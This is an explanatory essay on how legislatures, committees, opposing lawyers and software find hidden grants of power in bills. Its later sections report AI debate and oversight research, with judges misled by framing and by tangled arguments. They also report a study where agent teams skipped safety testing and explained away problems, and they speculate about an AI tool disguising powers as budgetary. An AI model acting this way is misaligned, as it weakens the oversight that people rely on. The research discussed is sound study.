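The comparison with existing law helps most with the repeal. A reader would see a line through the sentence that requires the legislature's approval, and would probably ask why. But Schedule 3 overrides the pollution statute and the Act protecting journalists' sources without changing their text, so a reader who relied on the comparison to find which laws the bill affects would miss both.

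A comparison with existing law would likewise have exposed one of the American provisions but not the other. The 2006 clause on interim US attorneys would have shown up because it deleted a 120-day limit from a statute. But the Ramseyer rule did not require a comparison, because negotiators added the clause in conference and the rule covers House committee reports, not conference reports. Section 222, the 2004 paragraph on tax returns, began with "notwithstanding" and amended no statute, so even a perfect comparison would have shown the tax privacy laws unchanged.

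A committee's comparison also goes out of date when the House amends the bill. Burke cited the 2025 defence bill, to which the House adopted 338 amendments after the committee had reported it. Staff can run the software again on the new version if they get the text before the vote and have time to read the result.

### Britain's memorandum on powers

The British government has to explain the powers in its bills as well as the wording they change. According to the Hansard Society, the department responsible for a bill writes and publishes a delegated powers memorandum, which identifies every delegated power, justifies it and sets out how Parliament will scrutinise its use. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Planning and Infrastructure Bill Memorandum*, for example, begins with a summary of the powers and then lists the Henry VIII powers separately.

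The procedure determines whether Parliament will hear about each use of the power. Under the affirmative procedure, a minister's regulations need the approval of both Houses. Under the negative procedure, they take effect unless either House objects in time. Some powers are not subject to any parliamentary procedure.

When ministers add powers to a bill by amendment, the department writes a supplementary memorandum. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Planning and Infrastructure Bill Supplementary Memorandum* (2025) covered five additions or changes that the government proposed on 13 October 2025.

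| What the minister could do | How | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Treat consent for work on a listed building as granted when a transport project needs it | Direction | None |
| Change the size above which a power station on public forestry land needs the minister's consent | Regulations | Affirmative |
| Ban or restrict wind turbines near seismic stations that listen for nuclear tests | Regulations | Affirmative if they amend an Act, otherwise negative |
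| Provide for directions that stop a council from refusing planning permission | Development order | Negative |
| Require changes to a statement by Natural England, the conservation agency, on how it will handle requests for advice that it need not answer | Direction | None |

The planning permission entry shows how much a memorandum can add to the text. The amendment alters one paragraph of a 1990 Act, which already allowed directions that stop councils from *granting* permission, so that directions can also stop them from refusing it. Few readers would have known why the government wanted this change, but the memorandum gives a reason that opponents of the policy can dispute. According to the memorandum, ministers can take over a planning application only while it is undecided, so a council could prevent this by refusing the application quickly.

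The entry on Natural England is less useful. The ministry said the minister should be able to require changes because government needed "sufficient control" over the agency's advice, which more or less restates the power. It added that it would not be appropriate for Parliament to consider the changes. A department has an incentive to make its powers sound modest, and it also decides what counts as a power.

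A memorandum on the Director bill would certainly list clause 41, and a reader would ask why the Director can make binding standards without a vote. But the department might leave out clause 2, on the grounds that designating a company is an administrative decision, not law-making. It could also leave out the repeal, because a repeal delegates nothing, and describe Schedule 3 in half a sentence as a rule about consistency. Each choice would be defensible, but readers still wouldn't learn from the memorandum that the Director could regulate a newspaper.

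### The Lords committee's objections

The memorandum goes to the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which examines almost all bills when they reach the Lords. Under its terms of reference, printed in reports such as *Passenger Railway Services (Public Ownership) Bill* (2024), the committee considers whether each bill delegates legislative power inappropriately and whether Parliament would have enough scrutiny over the use of that power. The House of Commons has no equivalent committee, so MPs have often finished voting on a bill before the Lords committee reports.

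The committee's report on the Railways Bill shows how it reads legislation. The bill creates Great British Railways, a public body that will run the tracks and most passenger trains. The committee objected to three of the bill's clauses in July 2026, according to Rail Technology Magazine's *Lords Committee Warns Railways Bill Powers Are “Wider Than Necessary”* (2026).

Clause 71 let ministers amend existing contracts with the companies that use the tracks. The Department for Transport said it needed this power for the changeover to the new body, and the committee accepted that some such power was reasonable. But the clause did not limit the power to the changeover. The department gave assurances that it would preserve the contracts' core rights as far as possible. The committee replied that it judges a power by what any government might do with it, and that such "assurances would not be necessary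 if the delegated power was more constrained" (Rail Business Daily, *House of Lords Committee ‘flags concerns’ with Railways Bill*). It wanted the Lords to write the stated purpose into the clause and to require the affirmative procedure.

The committee objected to a few words in clause 72, which looked like a stock provision. The clause let ministers make consequential changes to "this or any other Act", which could include Acts that Parliament had not yet passed. Most readers would overlook that phrase. The committee had read many similar clauses and knew that powers over future Acts are rare. Departments normally give a specific reason for such a power, but this department had given none. Clause 73 let ministers redefine "GBR infrastructure", a term the bill uses throughout. The department said that technology might change, but the committee found it hard to see why that would require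 a new definition and recommended deleting the power.

None of these recommendations binds the government. Parallel Parliament's *Railways Bill (Second sitting) Debate* (2026) records an earlier objection to the power over contracts. In January, six months before the committee objected, a witness told a Commons committee that the clause should be limited to making contracts work under the new structure. The witness did not expect the current government to misuse the clause, but asked, "if you are never going to use it, why have it in there?" Kyle Sampson had asked nearly the same question about the US attorneys clause in 2006, but to argue for using it.

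The committee does get results. After its *28th Report* (2025), on the Planning and Infrastructure Bill, the government amended clause 26 so that regulations under it would need the approval of both Houses. The clause lets ministers set up a scheme of financial benefits for households near new electricity lines. The concession was modest, because ministers kept the power and both Houses nearly always approve regulations. The government announced it in the same October memorandum in which it asked for the new powers in the table above, two of which had no parliamentary procedure.

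The House of Lords Constitution Committee (2018) credited the delegated powers committee with persuading governments to amend bills. It also found that departments increasingly decide whether to include a power based on whether Parliament will accept it rather than whether it is right in principle. If this is still true, the delegated powers committee probably deters departments from proposing some powers. It may also teach them which wording attracts the least attention.

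### Australia's published tests

Australia's Senate has had a Scrutiny of Bills Committee since 1981, and it examines every bill that comes before the Senate. It applies five tests, which the Senate has written into its standing orders. The committee must report whether a bill, "by express words or otherwise", does any of the following:

- trespasses unduly on personal rights and liberties
- makes people's rights or duties depend unduly on administrative powers that the bill does not define well enough
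- makes them depend unduly on decisions that nobody can review
- delegates legislative power inappropriately
- gives Parliament too little scrutiny over the use of legislative power

The last two closely match the British committee's remit. The second and third would also apply to the Director's power to designate "any other person", whether or not designation counts as law-making, because the bill sets no criteria and offers no appeal. The phrase "or otherwise" is also useful because it requires the committee to consider a bill's effect as well as its wording. Britain has nothing quite as compact, so *Compendium of Legislative Standards for Delegating Powers in Primary Legislation* (Vangimalla, 2022) derives the Lords committee's standards from 101 of its reports.

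The Australian committee publishes its comments in a digest, usually on the Wednesday of a sitting week. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Scrutiny Digest* page, each issue covers the bills from the previous sitting week, along with amendments, explanatory material and ministers' replies to earlier questions. If the Senate is likely to debate a bill before a reply is due, the committee expects the minister to reply before the debate. The Parliament of Australia's *Ministerial Responses* page lists overdue replies in red.

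In November 2025 the committee examined the Environment Protection Reform Bill, a rewrite of national environmental law. The committee's chair, Senator Dean Smith, reported seven major concerns. They included broad discretionary powers layered on one another, important matters left to delegated legislation, few opportunities for a tribunal to reconsider decisions, and "notifiable instruments", a type of official document that avoids full parliamentary scrutiny. Government, opposition and Greens senators on the committee agreed to the digest, so the minister could not easily dismiss it as an opposition attack.

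Parliament passed the bill before the end of that month. In return for the Greens' votes, the government accepted changes, including one that kept coal and gas projects out of a new fast-track process. That bargain explains the changes better than the committee's concerns do. The committee can ask a minister for reasons, but it can't delay a bill until the minister gives good ones.

A competition law bill went through even faster in May 2026. It let a minister declare exceptional circumstances, after which the competition regulator could exempt businesses from the usual rules. The House of Representatives received and passed the bill on 25 May, and it became law the next day, according to Australian Competition Law's *Competition and Consumer Amendment* (2026). Many speakers complained about the speed and the lack of scrutiny, as Australian Competition Law's *Competition and Consumer Amendment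 (Responding to Exceptional Circumstances) Bill 2026 passes* (2026) reports. The power was in plain view, but the timetable left little chance to check the rest of the bill for anything hidden.

### Powers that arrive late

Both systems work best on a bill that does not change after the committee has read it. The UK Parliament's *English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act 2026* (2026) page lists nine delegated powers memoranda. The Lords committee reported on the bill in January 2026, and its *50th Report* (2026) published the government's response in March. Four of the memoranda came after the January report, and the last two are dated 13 and 21 April, when the bill had almost finished its passage. The page lists no later report from the committee. The committee may have read the new memoranda and found nothing to object to, but members of either House had no published opinion on them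 to consult before voting.

The Planning and Infrastructure Bill also kept changing. On 6 November 2025, four months after the committee's report, the government proposed another power, to set priorities for how Natural England deals with harm to protected species. Its *Planning and Infrastructure Bill Supplementary Memorandum* (2025) for that power has the same date as the amendment. The department was as prompt as it could be, but the committee could not start work until the amendment was before the Lords.

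As a partial remedy, a committee of the Scottish Parliament examines the delegated powers in a bill twice, near the start and again after members have amended it. The Scottish Parliament's *Delegated Powers and Law Reform Committee* page records 20 bills at the first of these stages and 18 at the second in one reporting period. But when the UK government's Railways Bill gained a new power for Scottish ministers in February 2026, the Scottish election was too close for the committee to consider it, so the committee noted the power and left it for its successor (Scottish Parliament, 2026).

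These committees also do not review powers already in force. Electronic Immigration Network's *Lords committee raises concerns over Home Secretary’s power to change immigration rules* (2026) identifies section 3(1)(b) of the Immigration Act 1971 as the power the Home Office used to correct its mistake over transit passengers. Parliament granted that power about 20 years before the Lords had a delegated powers committee, and it received this attention only because the Home Office had made an error.

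### Recording what an AI system wrote

When an AI system has written part of a bill, the usual drafting file may not show where a clause came from. An email from an aide that says "new version attached" shows who sent the wording but not what the aide asked the AI for. To trace the clause, an office would need to know which tool wrote it, what instructions the tool was given, and who approved the result. It would also help to keep any other material the tool was given and its unedited output. The record for the repeal in the Director bill might look like this.

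| Record | Entry for Schedule 5 |
|---|---|
| Tool | Name and version of the model, with the date and time |
| Instruction | "Repeal section 12(4) of the Utilities Act, which is obsolete" |
| Material supplied | The Utilities Act and the agency's standard repeals schedule |
| Original answer | "In the Utilities Act, omit section 12(3)" |
| Later edits | None |
| Approval | The name of the lawyer who read section 12(3) and accepted its repeal |

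Anyone who compared the second and fourth rows would see the error. If the instruction had asked for section 12(3), the record would show who wanted the safeguard removed. The last row may help most before enactment, because a lawyer who must sign to confirm having read section 12(3) is more likely to read it.

The drafting offices of Congress, Britain and Australia do not appear to have published any rule in 2025 or 2026 that requires a record like this. Existing official rules mostly cover AI tools rather than the clauses drafted with them. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to keep publishing a yearly inventory of their uses of AI, but the order does not bind Congress, and an inventory entry for "drafting assistance" would not identify which sentences AI helped draft. Britain requires central departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly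 influence decisions affecting the public or deal with the public directly, which may well exclude a chatbot used by a drafter. The European Parliament's disclosure rule for staff comes closer to requiring such a record, but it does not cover the members who propose amendments.

Professional advice so far has been more general. Michelle Daley, president of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel, said in the Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026) that AI is a tool for a skilled drafter and that its output needs very careful checking. She added that AI is less reliable in places such as the Caribbean, where many laws are not online and a model may have to rely on news stories about them. Mauro Zamboni, a law professor at Stockholm University, would let AI gather and compare information but leave judgments about the law's direction to the legislature, according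 to Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026). Without a record, though, it would be difficult to tell afterwards whether a model had made such a judgment, because choosing which subsection to repeal can look like clerical work.

An aide can leave an embarrassing prompt out of the record, and a lobbyist's draft may arrive with no record. The House office also keeps its clients' communications confidential, so even a complete record might help its own attorneys and a later investigation, but not the members about to vote. An office could still ask everyone who submits finished text whether AI wrote any of it, and request the instructions the AI was given. If the client can't supply them, the office would have a good reason to have a lawyer read the bill instead of only formatting it.

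## What does review by an opponent add?

A lawyer in a drafting office asks whether a bill does what the client wants, while someone who could lose from the bill asks what other people could do to them under it, and so looks at different parts of the text. A proofreader would find nothing wrong with the Director bill, because "operator" has one meaning throughout and every cross-reference works. A lawyer for a company that the Director dislikes would start from a harm, such as an order the company couldn't resist, and ask who could issue it, who would have to obey it, and what would normally prevent it. Answering those questions would take the lawyer from clause 41 to the definition in clause 2, and then to the safeguard that Schedule 5 repeals.

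The opponent also has a reason to keep reading. Suppose one more day of review has a 1 in 50 chance of exposing a clause that would cost the opposing company $2 million. That day is worth $40,000 to the company on average, far more than most lawyers charge for a day's work. A neutral reader who earns the same whether or not they find the clause may stop once the text looks tidy.

Self-interest has drawbacks too. Opponents may exaggerate the danger of harmless clauses, and they won't report a clause that helps them. They also have to know that the text affects them. The newspaper in the Director example would probably never open a bill about electricity and water networks.

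### The Senate's Byrd rule

The US Senate has a formal procedure for review by opponents. Most contested bills need 60 of its 100 votes to end debate, but a reconciliation bill, which changes taxes and spending to meet budget targets, needs only a simple majority. This tempts the majority party to add unrelated policies to it. In 1985 Senator Robert Byrd counted 122 extraneous items in one such bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025), and the Senate adopted the rule now named after him.

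The rule defines six kinds of extraneous provision, including any that changes neither spending nor revenue. Most disputes are about whether a provision's budgetary effects are "merely incidental" to its other effects. This takes judgment, because no formula can weigh dollars against policy. In 2015 the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, concluded that repealing the requirement to have health insurance would fail the test. That repeal and the repeal of a similar requirement for employers would together have saved about $147 billion over ten years, but she thought the policy change was much larger than the budgetary one.

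For *The Senate's Shadow Doctrine*, Gould (2024) interviewed senior Senate staff about how this works. Staff from both parties send the parliamentarian papers on the disputed provisions, then argue for and against each one at a closed meeting that resembles an appeal court hearing. They call the process the "Byrd bath". The parliamentarian usually answers in a paragraph or less. If the majority keeps a provision that she has advised against, any senator can object to it during the debate, and the majority then needs 60 votes to save it.

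A successful objection removes only the offending words, sometimes a single word, so opponents don't have to hold up the whole bill, as they would to stop an ordinary rider.

The parliamentarian mostly considers a provision only if a senator or staff member raises it, so someone in the minority party has to find it first. In 2026, Republicans proposed nearly $70 billion for immigration enforcement. The Senate Budget Committee's *Senate Parliamentarian Advises Byrd Rule Violations in Republicans’ ICE and Border Patrol* quotes the committee's senior Democrat as saying his party was ready to examine "every line". The party has an interest in praising its own diligence in a press release like this one, but the parliamentarian did advise that several sections broke the Byrd Rule.

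The Byrd rule can stop a grant of power, but only indirectly. In 2025 the Senate parliamentarian advised against two such provisions, as The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian rejects GOP attempt to authorize states to conduct immigration enforcement* reported. One would have let the executive reorganise or abolish agencies without congressional oversight, and the other would have let agencies cancel spending Congress had approved. Both were plainly grants of power, but the test they failed concerns the budget, so a dangerous power with a large enough budgetary effect might have passed.

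The majority can also ignore the advice. Roll Call's *Partisan blame game falls on the Senate parliamentarian … again* (2026) reports that President Trump demanded that the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, be fired after she advised against $1 billion in Secret Service funding connected to a proposed White House ballroom. The Republican majority leader, John Thune, defended her. But if the presiding senator disregarded her advice and allowed a provision, opponents would need 60 votes to overturn the decision. Gould calls such defiance extraordinarily rare.

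### The contempt clause of 2025

In spring 2025, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee added a clause about contempt of court to their part of that year's budget bill. It was the last paragraph of 116 pages. When someone sues the government, a judge can issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, and can hold officials who disobey in contempt. A federal rule requires a person who wants an injunction early in a case to offer security, meaning money to compensate the other side if the injunction turns out to be wrong. But the law professor David Cole said in Roll Call's *GOP aims at contempt of court in House reconciliation text* (2025) that judges "almost never" ask for this in cases against the government.

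The clause barred courts from enforcing a contempt citation if nobody had given security, which judges routinely did not require. In Hohfeld's terms, the courts would have lost a power and officials would have gained an immunity. Like the repeal in the Director bill, the clause contained no words granting anyone anything.

Democrats on the committee noticed this by the time it met to approve the text. At that meeting, Jamie Raskin said the provision would strip courts of their power to hold an administration in contempt, and Hank Johnson proposed deleting it. The committee refused. One of its aides said the provision's aim was to stop frivolous lawsuits, and Mike Davis, who campaigns for Trump's judicial nominees, argued that judges should follow the existing rule on security.

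The clause then became broader. The committee's version prohibited courts from using "appropriated funds" to enforce a citation, but an amendment removed those words, so the version that the House passed on 22 May prohibited enforcement altogether. The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 1 Limitation on Enforcement of Contempt Orders* (2025) found that the clause would apply to past orders as well as new ones, and apparently to orders against companies and states as well as the federal government. It might also have covered permanent injunctions, for which courts don't generally require security. In new cases, a judge could easily have avoided the clause by requiring security of one dollar.

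Mike Flood, a Republican who voted for the bill, later told a town hall in Nebraska that "this provision was unknown to me when I voted for that bill", as 3 News Now reported. Democrats had attacked the clause in committee three weeks before that vote and explained the problem publicly. But they opposed the whole bill, so a Republican could easily miss or discount their complaint about one paragraph.

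The clause never reached a ruling in the Senate. Clark (2025), in *Reconciliation could stymie lawsuits against Trump*, reported that Senate leaders had replaced it with a different clause about security. Roll Call's *Injunction, immigration provisions caught in ‘Byrd rule’ review* (2025) says the new clause would have stopped judges from issuing early injunctions against the federal government unless the challengers put up enough money to cover the government's costs and damages. The parliamentarian advised that it broke the Byrd rule. Republicans had 53 seats, too few to override an objection, and the Democrat Dick Durbin announced that his party had removed the provision.

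According to Clark and Roll Call, Senate Republicans had already removed the original contempt clause, and the parliamentarian rejected its replacement after hearing arguments. Their account is more precise than The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian rejects GOP’s attempt to limit courts’ contempt powers*, which presented this as a ruling on the contempt clause. Republicans may have expected to lose an argument over the original, since some people had already suggested that it broke the rule.

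### The Byrd Bot

In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, the main conservative group in the House, published a $1.6 trillion plan for spending and tax cuts, prepared with help from a new AI tool. The group had trained the tool on thousands of documents about the Senate's Byrd rule, and Jodey Arrington, who chairs the House Budget Committee, called it the "Byrd Bot". It was meant to "generate compliant legislative text and preempt Democrat challenges", according to a summary of the plan in Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). Arrington told Deseret News (2026) that it would also help Republicans prepare their arguments for the parliamentarian.

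Lawyers have always tried to anticipate objections, and if a drafter drops a doubtful clause because of the tool, opponents get what they wanted without having to argue for it. But a drafter can also pass the test while keeping most of the policy. After the parliamentarian advised in 2015 that the Senate could not repeal the health insurance requirement through reconciliation, Republicans kept the requirement and cut the penalty for ignoring it to zero. She accepted that version, though some people argued that it amounted to repeal.

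A tool trained on such decisions could learn to make a grant of power look budgetary. If the Director bill were a reconciliation bill, a drafter could attach an annual fee to every designation, large enough to make clause 2 look like a way of raising revenue. The Director would have the same power over the newspaper, and the newspaper would also have to pay the fee.

The tool's predictions may not be very reliable, because much of the parliamentarian's past advice is missing from the public record. When senators redraft a provision after hearing her view in private, they create no formal precedent. The Senate Budget Committee published some of this advice in 2022, but most of it is too short to explain the reasoning. Democrats could build a similar tool from the same documents to look for provisions worth challenging.

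### How the other side reads a contract

In a contract negotiation, each party's lawyer reviews the other side's drafts as an opponent. The sender normally marks the changes, but a careful recipient compares each new draft with the last one instead of relying on the marks, because the sender may have left a change unmarked by accident or on purpose.

The lawyer can find a bad clause that has been there since the first draft by comparing the whole text with a standard form or with contracts the client has signed before. An investor's lawyer who did this with Zambia's 2012 bond would have noticed the government's power to amend its own debt. The comparison also shows omissions, which are otherwise hard to see. But if the standard form or earlier contracts contain the same bad clause, as many government bonds do, the new draft will look normal. Comparison also won't show how several ordinary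 clauses combine, which was the problem with J.Crew's loan.

In the last check, someone compares the signature copy, which the parties will sign, with the final agreed draft, including the schedules and any separate documents that the contract brings in by reference. Dayton-Hudson's representative skipped this check before signing the release that John Hand had retyped.

All of this assumes that the party at risk has a lawyer in the negotiation, which bond investors and new employees usually don't.

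### A model told to object

A legislator or small business without a lawyer could ask an AI system to play the opponent, with an instruction such as "Assume this text gives someone a power that nobody has mentioned. Name the holder, and show step by step how they could use it against a particular person." The best recent experiments on AI critics used programming problems, puzzles and factual questions, so they are only indirect evidence about bills and contracts.

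In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed an answer to a problem, a second copy of the model acted as critic and said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged answers without the critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known solutions. The researchers scored the judge using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it recognised correct answers and incorrect ones.

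| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7 or +14 points, depending on the judge's instructions |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1 point, which could be chance |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | None |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +16 points |

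Where the critic helped, judges improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong answers. On the programming tasks, a second advocate for the proposer's side did not produce the same gain, so the benefit came from the objections and not just the extra computing.

Pairings succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. When gpt-oss-20B judged without a critic, it did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in 16% to 31%, because it tended to summarise the objection without testing it. A busy legislator could easily do the same with an AI system's list of concerns.

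Further rounds of argument did not measurably improve the judge's accuracy. For an office with a limited budget, this suggests paying for one independent critique and spending the rest on someone to check it.

Debates between two models can also help people judge which statements are true. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 participants on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements in three turns each, of at most 100 words. The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single model argued for one statement and answered questions, accuracy did not improve.

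This is a real improvement from a poor starting point, but people still chose wrongly more than four times in ten. AI judges had mixed results. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. When the researchers weighted people's votes, groups chose correctly 65.3% of the time, more often than individuals did.

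A debater can also mislead without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a judge understands it. One model could accurately describe clause 41 of the Director bill as a power to update technical standards, while its opponent could just as accurately call it a power to regulate newspapers. A legislator who went only by how confident each model sounded would learn little.

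### Arguments too tangled to refute

Even an honest and capable opponent may be unable to locate the error in a long argument. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. Suppose a model defends a bill with an argument of 100 steps, and each step independently has a 99% chance of being sound. The chance that all of them are sound is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so the argument is probably flawed somewhere. But an opponent who picks one step to challenge will be wrong 99 times in 100. The judge sees a series of failed objections and may conclude that the bill is safe.

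In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate that tries to avoid this. One model divides its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, without having to identify the false one. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the models cooperate more, narrowing their disagreement to simple points that a weaker judge can check. For the Director bill, one such point would be whether section 12(3) currently requires the legislature's approval, which anyone with the Utilities Act can answer.

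An opponent of a bill can also ignore the long defence and describe one bad outcome. Elasky and colleagues' critics did something similar when they supplied an input that made a program fail. Similarly, a legislator can understand the example of the Director regulating a newspaper without refuting every reassurance about the bill. But that example is harder to verify than a program failure, which a programmer can reproduce, because it may depend on how a court later reads the word "technical".

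### What two reviewers both miss

The formula for comparing two readers' lists, *N* = *ab*/*m*, can help an office decide whether to keep looking. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 real problems in a draft, another finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The estimated total is

12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

Together they have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different problems, so about one remains. This estimate is meaningful only if both read the whole text without seeing each other's list and someone first removes the false alarms.

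This estimate can be far too low if both reviewers miss the same kinds of problem. Suppose the draft contains 25 problems, ten of them in repeals whose effect depends on other Acts. If neither reviewer looks up those Acts, they can find only the other 15. They might still produce lists of 12 and 10 with 8 in common, and the formula would still give 15, however many problems the repeals contained.

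More generally, let *p* be the average chance that the first reviewer finds a problem and *q* the average chance for the second. Let *c* be the covariance between them, which is positive when the problems that are hard for one reviewer also tend to be hard for the other. If the true total is *N*, the estimate will be roughly

*N* × *pq* / (*pq* + *c*).

When *c* is zero, this equals *N*. As *c* grows, the estimate falls further below the true number. For example, two copies of one model might each find 12 problems and share 11 of them. Together they have found 13, and the formula gives about 13, so the search looks complete, but the copies may have found the same problems because they read the text in the same way. Dividing the work by expertise makes the estimate too high. If a tax lawyer finds 12 problems and a transport lawyer finds 10, with only 2 in common, the estimate is 60, mostly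 because they were looking for different things.

In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the critic was a copy of the proposer and still caught many of its errors, presumably because checking an answer is easier than producing one. But when Carro and colleagues let panels of identical AI judges deliberate, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed.

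Models may also review familiar work too leniently. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that recent models preferred their own output to better work by humans. A model reviewing a bill it drafted might therefore mistake its own omissions for good style.

Adding agents can even reduce checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set two goals that no program could both meet: catching at least 95% of cases and keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Sometimes one agent did all the work, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight others running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases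 caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

Agents in teams were less likely to test whether the finished program was safe, and more likely to ignore or explain away a problem outside their own part. Asking them to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any part.

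These agents were building software, but dividing review of the Director bill among agents would carry the same risk, because each could approve its own part without checking how the parts work together. An office that uses a team of agents should make one of them responsible for tracing powers through the entire bill. It should also give the finished text to a different model or, preferably, to a lawyer whose client the bill would harm.

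## Can software list every power that a text grants?

No method published so far can list every power that a text grants. Political scientists have built several programs that search thousands of laws for delegated powers, and they find many of the powers that drafters state in the usual way. But most of these programs read one sentence or provision at a time, and the Director's power over the newspaper depends on four provisions and a section of another Act.

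### Counting powers and limits

The usual way to measure delegation comes from *Delegating Powers* (1999), a book for which the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran coded 262 US bills by hand. They compared the provisions that gave the executive authority with the limits on that authority. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2024), in *Measuring Delegation and Discretion in Democratic Political Institutions with Artificial Intelligence*, an incomplete draft, set out the arithmetic. Let *P* be the number of provisions in a law and *D* the number that delegate. Let *R* be the number of types of constraint on the researchers' list and *C* the number of those types that the law uses. Then

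delegation = *D* / *P*

constraint = *C* / *R*

discretion = delegation × (1 − constraint).

Epstein and O'Halloran listed 14 types of constraint, including spending limits, reporting duties and approval by another body. If 20 of a law's 200 provisions delegate power and the law contains 7 of the 14 types, its discretion score would be 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

Someone still has to decide what counts as delegating. The draft's definition covers any major provision that lets another public body move policy away from the status quo, for example by granting waivers, issuing subpoenas or choosing who receives a grant. It excludes a transfer of power from one executive official to another, unless the power becomes wider. That exclusion makes sense for measuring how much power a legislature gives away, but a reviewer looking for concealed grants would want to know if, for example, the authority to close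 power stations had moved from an independent inspector to the Director.

In *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws*, Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues (2023) criticised the constraint score because it ignores how often a law uses each type of constraint. One EU directive has the highest score in their data, 0.58, because it uses 7 of the 12 types that researchers list for EU law. But it has 551 provisions and imposes only 22 constraints.

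None of these scores measures how broad each power is. The Director bill has 200 provisions, so a coder who counted clauses 2 and 41 as delegations would give it a delegation score of 0.01. A bill of the same length with 20 provisions that each let an agency set a filing fee would score ten times as high. The score is therefore almost useless for finding a concealed grant, but the list of provisions counted as delegations could be very useful.

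### Rules that match a sentence

Vannoni, Ash and Morelli (2020) used grammar to compile such lists in *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts*. A program called a parser labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, and links the words that depend on one another. This shows whether the governor in a sentence is giving an order or receiving one. The researchers' rules then classify the sentence by its subject, its main verb and any modal verb, such as "shall" or "may".

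| Pattern | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Shall", "must" or "will" with an active verb | "The Governor shall act" | Delegation |
| "May" or "can" with an ordinary verb | "The Governor may act" | Permission |
| A modal verb with "not" | "The Governor shall not act" | Constraint |
| "Shall", "must" or "will" with a passive verb | "The Governor shall be considered" | Entitlement |

The first two labels would surprise a lawyer, because "shall" usually imposes a duty and "may" confers a power. Vannoni and colleagues count an instruction to act as a delegation to whoever must act. Anyone using their rules to find grants of power would also need to collect the permissions.

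Franchino had coded more than 150 European laws by hand. The program's counts explained 44% of the variation in his counts of delegations, but only 6% of the variation in his counts of constraints. In a separate blind check, the program and human coders agreed on more than 80% of a sample of delegations. The program was good enough at finding delegations to be used on decades of US state laws, which gave governors more power when one party controlled both the governorship and the legislature. Its poor result for constraints is a bigger problem for a reviewer, because removing a limit can enlarge a power, as it did for the interim US attorneys.

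Franchino and colleagues added two trained models, one to recognise institutions and one to recognise types of verb. Their program treats "the Commission shall inform the member states" as a constraint on the Commission, the EU's executive, but "the Commission shall apply" as a grant of power. On 276 major EU laws, its counts of constraints correlated with human counts at 0.64 for member states and 0.47 for the Commission, where 1 would mean the two counts rose and fell exactly together. The program also found too many constraints.

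Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues (2026) have since extended the method to delegation. *Identifying delegation and constraints in legislative texts* applies it to more than 600,000 sentences from 9,319 EU laws. The researchers report that the method performed very well when checked against human annotation and better than transformer models, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots.

### Classifiers that learn from examples

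A classifier learns from provisions that people have labelled instead of following written rules. Anastasopoulos and Bertelli (2019), in *Understanding Delegation Through Machine Learning*, trained one on Franchino's hand-coded laws and applied it to all EU directives and regulations from 1958 to 2017. According to *Supplementary Materials for Understanding delegation through machine learning*, the training data contained 8,417 provisions from 158 laws. About 15% of the provisions delegated power to member states and 6% to the Commission.

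Accuracy is misleading when so few provisions delegate power. A program that never found a delegation to the Commission would still classify about 94% of provisions correctly. Researchers therefore use recall, the share of real delegations that the program finds, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. They often combine the two in an F1 score, which was 0.75 for delegation to the Commission and 0.73 for delegation to member states. A reviewer who missed 10 of a bill's 40 powers and wrongly flagged 10 other provisions would also score 0.75.

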